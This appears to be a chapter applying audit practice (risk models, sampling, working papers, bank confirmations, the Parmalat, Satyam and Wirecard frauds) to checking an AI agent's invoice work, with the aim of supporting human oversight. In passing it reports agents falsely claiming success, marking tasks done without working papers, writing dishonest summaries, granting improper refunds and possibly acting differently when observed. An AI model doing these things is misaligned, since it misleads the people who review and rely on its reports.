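The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes into use. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. An agent that matches invoices would probably fall outside both annexes.

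Zhao objects that the article requires records without specifying which record settles which claim, or who should write it. The article is more specific about systems used for remote biometric identification. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Even for these systems, the article doesn't require anyone other than the system to write a second record. A firm could therefore log every event its agent reports and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

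### Where the framework stops

Zhao leaves out materiality, which is whether an error is large or serious enough to matter to someone relying on the work. Under the three verdicts, a one-cent error contradicts "every correction was right" just as much as the $72 error does. A company could partly solve this by writing a tolerance into the policy.

Sampling is harder to accommodate, because if the manager checks 60 of the 500 invoices and finds no errors, the verdict on all 500 is still undecidable. Financial auditors accept less than certainty. They aim for *reasonable assurance*, which means an acceptably low risk of a wrong opinion, and a well-chosen sample can help them reach it.

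There is little evidence that the method works in practice. Zhao constructed the email records for teaching, ran no agent and did not test the method. The chapter proposes a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count correct and incorrect verdicts. The test would also measure how long each check takes, which matters to a manager who delegated the job to save time.

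Checking some policies also requires interpreting the wording in the records. A program can compare $21 with $18, but it can't decide from a record's fields alone whether "premium white office paper" on an invoice is the "A4 copier paper" on the order. Even with complete records, the manager would still have to decide whether the two descriptions meant the same thing. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, and treat rules such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer" as an open problem.

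## Deciding how much to check: risk, materiality and sampling

Before the twentieth century, many auditors examined every transaction in the period under audit. American companies then grew so quickly that auditors could test only a selection, according to the *Proposed Audit Guide* (1982), a draft from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). For decades they had no agreed way to decide how large the selection should be. In 1955 the institute compared the tests that several accountants thought necessary for the same audit and found no clear pattern.

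Auditors can decide how many items to check based on how much risk of a wrong conclusion they are willing to accept. A finance manager can do the same for 500 invoices handled by an AI agent.

### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) traces it to three other risks:

- *Inherent risk* is how prone the figures are to serious error before anyone applies controls.
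- *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time.
- *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a serious error that exists.

An error survives only if it occurs, gets past the controls and then gets past the auditor. The usual model therefore multiplies the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

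Suppose half of an agent's batches contain too many errors, the company's controls miss half of those batches, and the manager's own check misses 20% of the bad batches that get past the controls. She would wrongly approve 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of all batches.

The auditor sets only detection risk. Inherent and control risk belong to the company, so the auditor can only assess them. When they are high, the auditor must lower detection risk by using better procedures or testing more items. The manager has slightly more freedom because she can add a control, such as a second approval for large corrections, but she needs evidence that it works before she relies on it. An auditor who has not tested a company's controls treats control risk as 100%, and the manager should do the same for controls she has not tested.

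An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons, such as this month's spending against last month's, miss an error and the risk that tests of individual items miss it. The calculations below assume that the manager makes no broad comparisons, so her detection risk depends entirely on the invoices she opens.

### Which errors matter

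An error is *material* if it would change the decision of someone relying on the work. For company accounts, the PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses a test from the US Supreme Court, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. The manager has fewer readers, but she can apply a similar test to them. For example, a $30,000 error might change the costs the company reports for the month.

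Auditors set a materiality figure before they start, then plan their tests around a lower figure, the *tolerable misstatement*. The gap leaves room for errors they don't find or the company doesn't correct. If $30,000 is material for the batch, the manager might plan around $25,000. Auditors also set lower limits for sensitive items, such as dealings between a company and its directors. The manager might do the same for suppliers with ties to her staff.

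Some errors matter because of their kind, however small they are. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) responded to companies that treated any error under 5% as immaterial, and accepted that threshold only as a first step. A much smaller error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement, raises managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction.

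An agent's errors can also matter when the amounts are small. Sending $50 to the wrong bank account is worse than a $50 arithmetic error, because the next payment to that account could be $50,000. Splitting a $120 correction into two of $60 to get under an approval limit matters even if the total is right.

The PCAOB says auditors ordinarily can't design tests for errors that are material only because of their kind. The manager can do a little better, since a program can search the accounting database's change log for every change to a supplier's bank details, but she can only search for the kinds of error she has thought of.

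She should also fix her limits before she sees any results. Munter (2022), writing for the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, described companies that argued that the circumstances of a large error made it immaterial. A manager who chose the agent may be tempted to argue the same way.

### How many invoices to check

The manager needs two numbers. The *tolerable error rate*, p, is the share of wrong invoices at which she would reject the batch. Her detection risk here, β, is the chance she accepts of missing the problem.

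Suppose a share p of the invoices is wrong. An invoice drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n invoices drawn at random are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the chance that her sample looks perfect even though the batch has reached the limit. She wants it to be no larger than β:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ β

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(β). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

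n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

If more than p of the invoices are wrong, a perfect sample is even less likely, so the formula covers worse batches too.

Suppose the manager accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100% for a new agent. Under the risk model, β is then 5% divided by control risk.

| Control risk | β | Tolerable error rate, p | ln(β) / ln(1 − p) | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
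| 100% (no reliance on controls) | 5% | 5% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 44.9 | 45 |
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 298.1 | 299 |

Controls that catch half of the bad batches save her only 14 invoices. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% costs her 240 more.

These figures do not include the finite-population correction, which accounts for her drawing from only 500 invoices and never drawing the same one twice. The correction would lower the first two figures by a few invoices and the third to 225.

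The PCAOB gives the same 5% and 10% for β, although its table is about amounts of money and the invoice example applies these values to the share of invoices that are wrong. In another example, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of an error rate above 5% is acceptably low.

### When the sample contains an error

If one of the 59 invoices is wrong, the manager can't accept the batch at the 5% risk she agreed to, even though the sample's error rate is only 1.7%. A batch with 5% of its invoices wrong would produce at most one error in a sample of this size about 20% of the time, four times that risk. At 5% risk, she can now say only that the batch's error rate is below about 7.8%.

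A larger sample does not prevent this. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's sampling guide, gives the upper limit on the error rate for a sample of 300 items as 1.0% with no errors, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two.

To allow for one error at a limit of 5%, she would have to plan a sample of 93 from the start. If she checks 59, finds an error and then adds another 34, the overall risk of accepting a batch with 5% wrong rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%, because a batch that failed the first check can still pass the second.

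Rejecting every batch with an error in the sample also means rejecting many acceptable batches. If 1% of the invoices in a batch are wrong, which is well within her limit, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them and causing her to reject the batch. If she checked 93 invoices and allowed one error, the chance of rejection would be about 24%.

Professional rules differ on how to treat a single error. The PCAOB suggests that two or more errors in a sample of 60 would make the risk unacceptably high, and leaves a single error to the auditor's judgement. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development is stricter. It tells auditors who test compliance with a rule to expect no exceptions, and treats even one as a sign of noncompliance (HUD OIG, 2011). Materiality then affects how auditors report it.

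The auditor must also ask what caused the error, because a misread digit may affect one invoice but a misunderstood instruction could affect all of them. The manager should look for the cause before deciding whether to extend the sample, since knowing it may let her find every affected invoice.

### A review plan for the 500 invoices

The AICPA's draft guide describes a company that bought $2 million of buildings and equipment. Five purchases made up $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones made up the rest. The auditor might examine all five large purchases, then consider a sample of the 400. The manager can divide the agent's work similarly, though she also has to consider which actions the company could not undo.

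Suppose 30 of the 500 ledger entries are above $1,000, and the agent corrected 12 of the smaller ones.

| Part of the agent's work | Number | How many to check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and emails to suppliers | As many as the independent logs show | All, before they take effect if possible |
| Ledger entries above $1,000 | 30 | All |
| Smaller entries that the agent corrected | 12 | All |
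| Smaller entries that the agent left alone | 458 | 59, drawn at random |

She would check 101 invoices, about a fifth of the batch, plus the actions that are hard to undo. If 5% of the 458 smaller entries were wrong, that would be about 23 entries. None is above $1,000, so together they could overstate the company's debts by at most $23,000, which is within her $25,000. The $1,000 threshold does not protect her against understatement, because an entry of $900 could stand for a debt of $9,000. She would need the suppliers' statements to check for that.

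She should make her list of invoices from the mailroom's register and her list of changes from the database, not from the agent's log. She should wait until the agent has finished before she draws the 59. The PCAOB warns that people may work differently when someone observes them, and an agent might likewise treat some invoices differently if it could see which ones she would open.

For each invoice, she opens the original, the purchase order and the warehouse's receiving note, works out the right amount, and only then looks at the ledger and the agent's explanation. If a document is missing and she can't check the invoice another way, she counts the invoice as an error, as auditors usually do when they test a control.

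This plan would catch the agent's mistake on invoice 217, where the supplier delivered too few boxes, because that invoice is one of the 12 corrections. She can't use that mistake to estimate the error rate of the other invoices, because under the PCAOB's rules, results from items an auditor picked for a reason don't extend to the rest. But she does learn that the mistake happened because nobody told the agent to look at receiving notes, so every short delivery in the batch could have the same error.

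At this point, a program that compares the quantities on all 500 invoices with the receiving notes would be more useful than another sample. Auditors increasingly work this way. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes PCAOB research finding that some auditors use software to test every item in an account. The manager would still need a sample for anything that takes judgement, such as whether two descriptions refer to the same paper. The program must also read the original records, not quantities that the agent extracted.

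For later batches, the manager can replace the 100% for inherent risk with the measured share of earlier batches in which too many invoices were wrong. She should never set it from the agent's stated confidence, since agents have often claimed success in runs that failed. The agent's doubts are more useful, so if it reports that it was unsure about invoice 340, she should add that invoice to her list. She should not take any invoice off the list because the agent was sure about it.

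### The dispute over the formula

In Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, an accountant at the firm Clarkson Gordon argued that multiplying the risks answers the wrong question. The product is the chance, before the check, that a batch will be both bad and approved. A manager who has just found no errors needs to know how likely it is that the batch in front of her is bad. The batches in which she would have found an error no longer count, which leaves only the bad ones that slipped through and the ones that were good all along. If I, C and D stand for inherent, control and detection risk, the chance is

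I × C × D / (I × C × D + (1 − I)).

In one of Leslie's examples, inherent risk is 75%. The controls miss 30% of serious errors, the broad comparisons miss 40% and the detailed tests miss 25%. Multiplying the four percentages gives a risk of 2.25%. Leslie's formula gives 8.26%, more than three times as much.

The difference affects how many invoices the manager should check. The next table applies both formulas to her batch, assuming she does not rely on controls and sets both the tolerable error rate and the audit risk at 5%.

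| Share of earlier batches that were bad | Invoices to check, multiplying the risks | Invoices to check, Leslie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 36 |
| 50% | 45 | 58 |
| 75% | 53 | 79 |
| 90% | 57 | 101 |

The two formulas nearly agree for a fairly reliable agent, but multiplication gives a dangerously small sample for a poor one. A manager who multiplies, knowing that three batches out of four were bad, would check 53 invoices, fewer than the 59 she would check if she knew nothing about the agent.

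The figure of 59 assumes an inherent risk of 100%, by which auditors mean that they don't rely on inherent risk being low. Taken literally, 100% would mean that the batch is certainly bad, and then no clean sample should change her mind. Leslie's formula gives a similar figure, 58, for an even chance that the batch is bad, so 59 is a reasonable start for an agent with no record, but too few for an agent with a bad one.

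Defenders of the multiplication say it is only a planning aid, but Leslie replied that auditors should plan with the same model they use to judge the results. An AICPA standard had also stated that if auditors set inherent risk at 100%, the real risk would ordinarily be lower than the calculated one. Leslie showed that this holds only until the chance of a serious error reaches about 50%. Above that, auditors check too little, and their extra checking in other audits does not help the investors who lose money.

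Leslie acknowledged that his formula is crude, since it treats every batch as either free of errors or exactly at the limit. When he instead spread the probability evenly over all possible error rates, a clean sample of 100 left a 4.67% chance that 3% or more of the items were wrong, almost the same as the 4.76% from the ordinary sampling formula. But when he put half of the probability just below the limit and half just above it, a clean sample left a nearly 50% chance that the error rate was above the limit, because a sample of that size can't distinguish two such similar rates.

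Neither approach fully replaced the other. In *Audit Risk Modelling*, Woodhead (1992) described multiplication as the familiar approach in the US and the UK, and a formula like Leslie's as the Canadian one. The PCAOB's sampling standard still includes the multiplication, with a warning that it does not cover every factor.

Cushing and Loebbecke also objected in 1983 that the risks are not independent. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler compare two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently more prone to serious errors. The same controls are more likely to let a serious error through at the riskier firm, so an auditor who looks only at the controls will set control risk too low there. Multiplying the risks is still correct if control risk means the chance that the controls miss that particular firm's errors, but an auditor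 has to estimate that chance.

The three researchers found that auditors took their earlier risk assessments into account when making later ones, and concluded that auditors can be trusted to combine them. That conclusion is fair for experienced auditors but less reassuring for a manager estimating control risk for an agent. Her controller may have caught half of the clerks' mistakes, many of them obvious typing errors, and still approve a plausible figure of $720 that matches the purchase order.

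All of these inputs are judgements, and even changes that look small matter. If the manager assumes a control risk of 50% when it is 90%, checking 45 invoices leaves her with an audit risk of about 9% instead of 5%.

### Where sampling is weak for agents

A random sample is a poor way to find a single disastrous action. If one of the 458 smaller entries is a disguised payment to a fraudster, a sample of 59 has a 13% chance of including it. The plan therefore requires a check of every action that is hard to undo, but this works only if someone has recognised that type of action as dangerous and an independent log records the action.

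Agents' errors also tend to share a cause. Suppose one supplier prices its paper per pair of boxes, and the agent reads every price as the price of one box, so it gets all 23 of that supplier's invoices wrong. A random sample is as likely to include one of these errors as it would be if they were scattered, but the first 59 invoices in the pile might include none. When the manager finds one, she should check every invoice from that supplier. She can also group the invoices by supplier or layout and sample from each group, as the PCAOB allows when auditors test amounts.

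When errors share a cause, an agent's track record is less informative than it looks. Twenty past batches contain 10,000 invoices, but if one misunderstanding can spoil a whole batch, they are closer to 20 observations. If the manager applies the sampling formula to batches and all 20 were good, she can conclude only that fewer than about 14% of batches are bad, at a 5% risk of being wrong. She would need 59 good batches in a row to conclude, at the same risk, that fewer than 5% are bad.

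She may never get that far with the same agent. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the old error rate describes only the previous model. In Anthropic's own test, one Claude model wrote dishonest summaries far more often than another, so a change of model can make a large difference in either direction. After an update, she should reset inherent risk to 100%. She may need to do the same after a new prompt, tool or type of invoice. She could get a first estimate sooner by testing the new version on old invoices for which she already knows the right answers, though it might make mistakes that those invoices don't reveal.

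The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. Auditors use the term *nonsampling risk* for the danger that she misses some, and the PCAOB treats it as negligible in the risk model if the auditors' work is well supervised. A manager checking invoices has no such supervision. If she notices only 80% of the errors, a 5% error rate looks to her like 4%, and she needs to check 74 invoices instead of 59. If she compares the invoices only with purchase orders, she could check all 500 and still miss every short delivery.

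## Records a stranger to the job can review

The finance manager who checks a sample of 59 invoices wrote the agent's instruction and knows the suppliers, so she can guess what a vague sentence in its report means. She may not notice this advantage, but her successor won't have it, and neither will an outside accountant who looks into a payment a year later. Auditors have to write their files for readers without this background, and the rule that requires this is a useful model for the records an agent should leave.

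### What goes into an audit file

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* covers *audit documentation*, also called working papers, the written record of the basis for an auditor's conclusions. This record must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" (a single assignment, such as one year's audit) to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it and when.

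In the invoice job, the nature of the procedure is comparing each invoice with its purchase order. Its timing is the date of the run, and its extent is the number of invoices the agent looked up. The statement "I checked the invoices" describes the nature only vaguely and omits the timing and extent.

Auditors must also identify the items they inspected. For an ordinary sample, they list each document's number. If they picked items at regular intervals, they can give just the source, the starting point and the interval, such as every 40th invoice starting from number 452. They must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. They also write an *engagement completion document*, which lists every significant finding and either explains it or cites the papers that explain it.

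The PCAOB's rule defines "experienced" as having a reasonable understanding of auditing and having studied the company's industry and the accounting and auditing issues relevant to it. During the consultation on the rule, some commenters argued that only a partner with years of experience could understand everything in a file. Under the definition, an auditor can't excuse an obscure file by saying that its reader was too junior. The definition also excludes complete beginners, so auditors don't have to explain basic terms such as "purchase order" in the file.

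The standard doesn't define *no previous connection*, but in its ordinary sense the phrase excludes anyone who did or supervised the work and could fill a gap in the file from memory. A partner who ran the audit would not qualify as the reader, even with thirty years' experience.

A suitable reader for the invoice job would be an accounts clerk from another division. He knows that a delivery can fall short of an order, but he doesn't know that "the usual tolerance" at this company means one cent. The manager is too close to the job, and a new intern knows too little about invoices. The manager can easily try the test by giving such a clerk the file for three invoices and asking him to repeat the check without talking to anyone.

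### Why auditors have to write it down

Appendix A of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) traces the wording to the documentation standard for government audits issued by the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). The office's auditors had long reviewed government audits in which they took no part. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced a similar outside review, by PCAOB inspectors, for audits of listed companies.

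The PCAOB reasons that if nothing in the file shows that an auditor carried out an important procedure, it is doubtful whether anyone did. The people who know what happened may also have left before the next audit. The board originally wanted to borrow a rule from California law, which presumes that auditors did not do work they did not document, unless they can prove otherwise. It dropped that wording because commenters feared that courts would adopt the presumption. But it kept much of the effect by requiring auditors who lack documentation to produce "persuasive other evidence" that they did the work.

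An *audit program* is a list of planned steps, which staff initial as they complete them. The PCAOB accepts the list as evidence of planning but only as limited evidence of the work, and expects working papers to support the initials. Someone can initial a step without having done it. An agent may produce a similar record when it marks items on a to-do list complete, such as "Check invoices 1–500: done", without keeping working papers.

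### Closing the file

Auditors must finish their procedures and obtain their evidence before they release their report. They then have a set period to assemble the final file, which the PCAOB cut in 2024 from the original 45 days to 14. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) explains that electronic tools have made assembly faster than it was on paper. A shorter period also leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly and lets inspectors start sooner.

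Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024 must follow the 14-day limit for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. For all other firms, the date is 15 December 2025, so a small firm whose clients use the calendar year will first have to comply when it audits 2026. The current version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* also announces amendments for 15 December 2026, but those concern two other paragraphs and don't affect the limit.

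Once the file has closed, nobody may remove anything from it, and the firm must keep it for seven years from the release of the report. Auditors may add to it if they record the date, the preparer's name and the reason. The PCAOB expects late additions to be lower in quality than notes made during the work.

A company could close an agent's file as soon as the run ends, because software doesn't need a fortnight to assemble it. The scaffolding could store the report, the trace and copies of the independent logs where the agent can't edit them. If someone later finds that the agent was wrong about an invoice, the company would add a dated note to the file beside the original statement.

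### The invoice report, rewritten

An agent might finish the invoice job with a report like this:

> I checked all 500 invoices against their purchase orders. I found 12 mismatches and corrected them in the ledger. The ledger is now accurate.

The clerk from the other division can't review this work because he doesn't know which 500 invoices the agent means, what it compared, or which 12 entries it changed. He could only redo the whole job. The next version gives him a starting point for his review.

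| Rewritten report | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| *Task.* Check every invoice received from 1 to 31 August 2026 against its purchase order and correct mismatches. Full instruction in file A. | Judge the work against what the company asked for, and notice that nobody mentioned the warehouse |
| *Invoices covered.* The mailroom's register lists 500. I looked up all of them except as stated below. | Compare the list with a source that the agent does not control |
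| *Procedure.* I compared supplier, quantity and unit price, and ignored differences of one cent or less. I did not open receiving notes. | Repeat the check, and see that it could not have found a short delivery |
| *Results.* 487 matched and 12 did not. I could not check invoice 340, because its order is not in the purchasing system. | Account for all 500, and follow up invoice 340 |
| *Corrections.* Invoice 217, order 3382: 40 boxes ordered at $18.00, billed at $21.00. Ledger changed from $840.00 to $720.00 at 10:42:09. See trace entries 435 to 437. The other 11 are in file B in the same form. | Open the order, recalculate the amount, and find the edit in the trace and in the database's change log |
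| *Contrary information.* Invoice 217 cites a new price list with boxes at $21.00. I found no agreed change to the order. | Ask the purchasing department whether the company had accepted the new price |
| *Approval.* The correction to invoice 217 is above $100. I found no approval by the controller. | See that the agent broke the approval rule |
| *Work and review.* Account agent-04, with the model and prompt versions in file A. Run completed on 14 September 2026. Nobody has reviewed it yet. | Know which system did the work, and that no second check has taken place |
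| *Conclusion.* 499 ledger entries agree with their purchase orders. I have not established that these are the amounts owed. | See how far the conclusion reaches |

A program could fill in much of this from the logs, which would give the agent fewer chances to get it wrong. The rest is still the agent's own account. The added detail makes each statement checkable, but a reader can't tell a false statement from a true one without following the reference.

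The manager needs to keep a file on her own check too. If she writes only "sample reviewed, no errors", her successor can't tell which 59 invoices she opened or whether she looked at the receiving notes.

### Why the trace or the summary alone is not enough

A complete trace fails the test if the reviewer can't find the procedure in it. The trace of the invoice run contains about 1,000 tool calls, in whatever order the agent chose. The entry for order 3382 shows that the agent retrieved the order, but not whether it then compared the quantity, the price or neither. Any comparison took place inside the model, between tool calls.

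The PCAOB requires a clear link between the working papers and the significant findings, which a plain list of tool calls doesn't provide. It doesn't require auditors to record every conversation or interim conclusion.

Keyword searches of a trace can also miss relevant events. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe investigating unexpectedly low scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Reading a few transcripts suggested that some agents had declined to carry out key steps, so the researchers searched for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that the models had worded differently. The researchers recommend organising logs into a database that reviewers can filter, reading a sample by hand, and having people check what automated searches find.

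Invoice numbers have a fixed form, so a reviewer could find a skipped invoice fairly easily. The reviewer would have much more trouble finding every place where the agent decided that two descriptions referred to the same paper.

A summary alone is not enough because it contains no evidence. Even the rewritten report offers only a claim that the agent opened order 3382, and an audit file must show that the work was done. The agent's file therefore needs both the report, as a kind of completion document, and the trace and independent logs it refers to.

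### What logs add to a test score

Companies often choose an agent by its benchmark scores, and most benchmarks record only whether the agent reached the right result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can mislead in three ways. A score may misstate what an agent can do, for example because the agent found the answers online or lacked a necessary tool. An accurate score may be a poor guide to how the agent performs in ordinary use. A correct result can also hide harmful steps the agent took to reach it.

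They illustrate this with τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve an airline's simulated customers. They analysed the logs of 13 models and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, and other tasks had ambiguous instructions or mistakes in the database or grading. On average, the models would succeed five times out of five on 20.8% of the original tasks and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones, so their average on the flawed tasks must have been below 2%.

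The researchers started their search for flaws with tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing the flawed tasks was likely to raise the average. But they also checked the tasks by hand, and another team had already found many of the same problems.

The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old, scored about the same on the sound tasks. But when the simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

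Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not replace log analysis, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Results alone are not enough either. A test is supposed to predict future behaviour, and an agent that succeeded through a shortcut may fail when conditions change. Results could also mislead in the invoice job. If the clerks had entered 488 of the 500 invoices correctly, an agent that did nothing would leave the ledger 97.6% correct.

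A more serious objection is that reading the logs takes a lot of work. The researchers use language models for much of it, reasoning that finding one kind of behaviour in a log is easier than doing the original job. They still want people to validate the results, and they don't claim that log analysis alone is sufficient.

### When the label is wrong

To avoid reading every trace, evaluators often use programs that reduce each one to labels such as "correct" or "verified". In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested such labels by giving agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer in about 15% of calls. Their program labelled a trace "verified" if the agent repeated an earlier calculation.

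A human reviewer agreed with that label on 67 of 81 traces. But the reviewer found a genuine check in only six traces, so labelling every trace "not verified" would have matched the reviewer on 75. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program labelled 16 traces as verified, and the reviewer accepted four of them. In the other 12, the program had counted a repeated calculation as a check when it was not one, for example because the agent was stuck in a loop.

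The reviewer had chosen the traces and could see the program's labels, so these figures don't give a general error rate. Two other people labelled a random sample without seeing any labels, and they agreed with each other no better (kappa 0.29). Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a check. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The agent had corrected the mistake, but the program found no verification.

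Agents were much less careful when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. In a second task, they had to look up the energies of molecules, and some look-ups returned wrong values. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases that the program could decide, and repeated only 2 of 718 faulty look-ups.

The agent depends on the purchasing system to know what the company agreed to pay, just as it would depend on a tool for a molecular energy but not for 2 × 3. If the system wrongly returned $21 for order 3382, the agent would probably accept it and report that invoice 217 matched. A label such as "price verified" would then hide the error. When a tool supplies something like a financial record, Adeniji and colleagues recommend showing the tool's original output, the value the agent used and the label together. A reviewer could then compare the $21 with the order itself.

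### Asking the agent to explain later

A manager might object that an agent doesn't need to document its work, because it will answer any question she has later, such as what happened to invoice 217.

Some auditors made a similar argument about themselves, objecting that if oral explanations didn't count, nobody could prove that undocumented work had taken place. The PCAOB replied that an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive evidence by itself. Memories fade, staff leave, and reconstructing what someone did months earlier is very difficult. An explanation also should not contradict the documents, and reviewers should consider the credibility of the person giving it.

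An agent's later answer should be treated as an oral explanation, even though it is written, because the agent composes it on request after the work is over. An auditor remembers at least something of the job, but an agent without the trace can only describe what an agent with the same instruction would probably have done. With the trace, it can give a better answer, but so could another model or a person reading the trace, and the answer then depends on the documentation it was supposed to replace.

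The use that the PCAOB does allow suits agents well. An agent with access to the trace can quickly find the entries for invoice 217, which helps as long as it gives the entry numbers and the reviewer opens the entries. If the agent says it also compared the receiving note, but neither the trace nor the warehouse system's access log shows that anyone opened one, the reviewer should not accept the claim. The agent's reason for preferring the order to the supplier's new price list is harder to check afterwards because the tool calls don't contain it, so the reviewer needs a note that the agent wrote when it made the choice.

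## Evidence supplied by the party being checked

An audit file can be clear, complete and properly dated and still contain a forged letter that leads the reader to the wrong conclusion. To judge a document, the reader also has to know who wrote it, who passed it on, and who had a chance to change it. Auditors trust independent outsiders more than sources inside a company, but a letter on a bank's letterhead is outside evidence only if the bank sent it.

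The auditors of Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard accepted documents that showed bank balances but had not come from the banks. In each case, a large part of the money did not exist.

### Parmalat's bank letter

The Italian dairy group Parmalat reported that it had €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The account was supposedly in the name of Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, had a document dated 6 March 2003 in which the bank appeared to confirm the balance. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reported at the time that the auditor relied on this document to certify Bonlat's accounts. The figure then went into the accounts of the whole group.

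According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2003), the account did not exist and the confirmation was a forgery. The CFO's *Parmalat* reports that, according to Italian prosecutors, the forger used a scanner and the papers then went to the auditors. Parmalat settled the SEC's lawsuit in July 2004 (SEC, 2004), so the SEC's claims there remained allegations. But the company had already admitted that its 2002 accounts overstated its assets by at least €3.95 billion.

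The group's figures had looked odd for some time. Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, quote a Merrill Lynch analyst who asked in December 2002 why the group kept borrowing while its cash holdings grew. Most other analysts seemed unconcerned. Nobody could settle the question by studying the accounts more closely, because the accounts already included the false balance.

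A year later, Consob, Italy's securities regulator, told Grant Thornton to find out whether the account was real. The auditors wrote to the bank, which replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the March document was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. The auditors had not had an answer directly from the bank before, and getting one took a single exchange of letters. Ten days after the bank's reply, a court declared Parmalat's main operating company insolvent.

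Such a check also works only if the checker wants to know the answer. Ferrarini and Giudici report allegations that two partners in Grant Thornton's Italian firm knew about the fraud and had suggested setting up Bonlat. If the allegations are true, a rule about how to contact banks would have done little until Consob pressed the auditors from outside. This is one reason it matters who appoints the checker.

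### Satyam and Wirecard

Satyam was an Indian outsourcing company audited by Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers. The auditors held what looked like confirmations of its bank balances. But they had let Satyam's managers send the requests to the banks and bring back the replies, so the managers could supply any answer they liked.

In January 2009, Satyam's chairman confessed to the fraud in a letter to the board. According to the SEC, which sanctioned the auditors in 2011, more than $1 billion of the reported cash was fictitious. The auditors had confirmed the balances in form only, so a reviewer who just checked the file for bank replies would have found them.

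Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in escrow accounts that a trustee supposedly held for it in Asia. Its auditor, EY, had confirmations from the trustee and documents from Wirecard. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had gone three years without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. The trustee was nominally an outsider, but his confirmations could not replace confirmation from the bank.

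By then the accounts had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Those banks said in June 2020 that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client. The company became insolvent within days. A Munich court declared its 2017 and 2018 financial statements void in 2022. A year later, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

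### What the rules require

Auditors can get evidence that hasn't passed through the company by using *confirmation*, which means asking a third party, such as a bank, to verify a fact. Under AS 2310, the US standard on confirmation, auditors must choose what to confirm, send the request themselves and receive the reply directly from the third party. For cash at a bank, they may instead read the bank's records directly. They also need a reliable address for the third party, because a letter to an address that the company made up goes back to the company.

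A company being audited produces much of the evidence itself, such as a list of unpaid invoices printed from the ledger. No outsider can confirm such a list as a whole. AS 1105 therefore requires the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls meant to ensure them. The auditor must also judge whether the list is precise and detailed enough for its purpose.

A supplier's emailed invoice falls between these two cases because an outsider wrote it but the auditor gets it from the company. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers external information that a company provides electronically. Part (a) requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. Part (b) requires the auditor either to test whether the company changed the information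 and evaluate the effect of any changes, or to test the controls over its handling.

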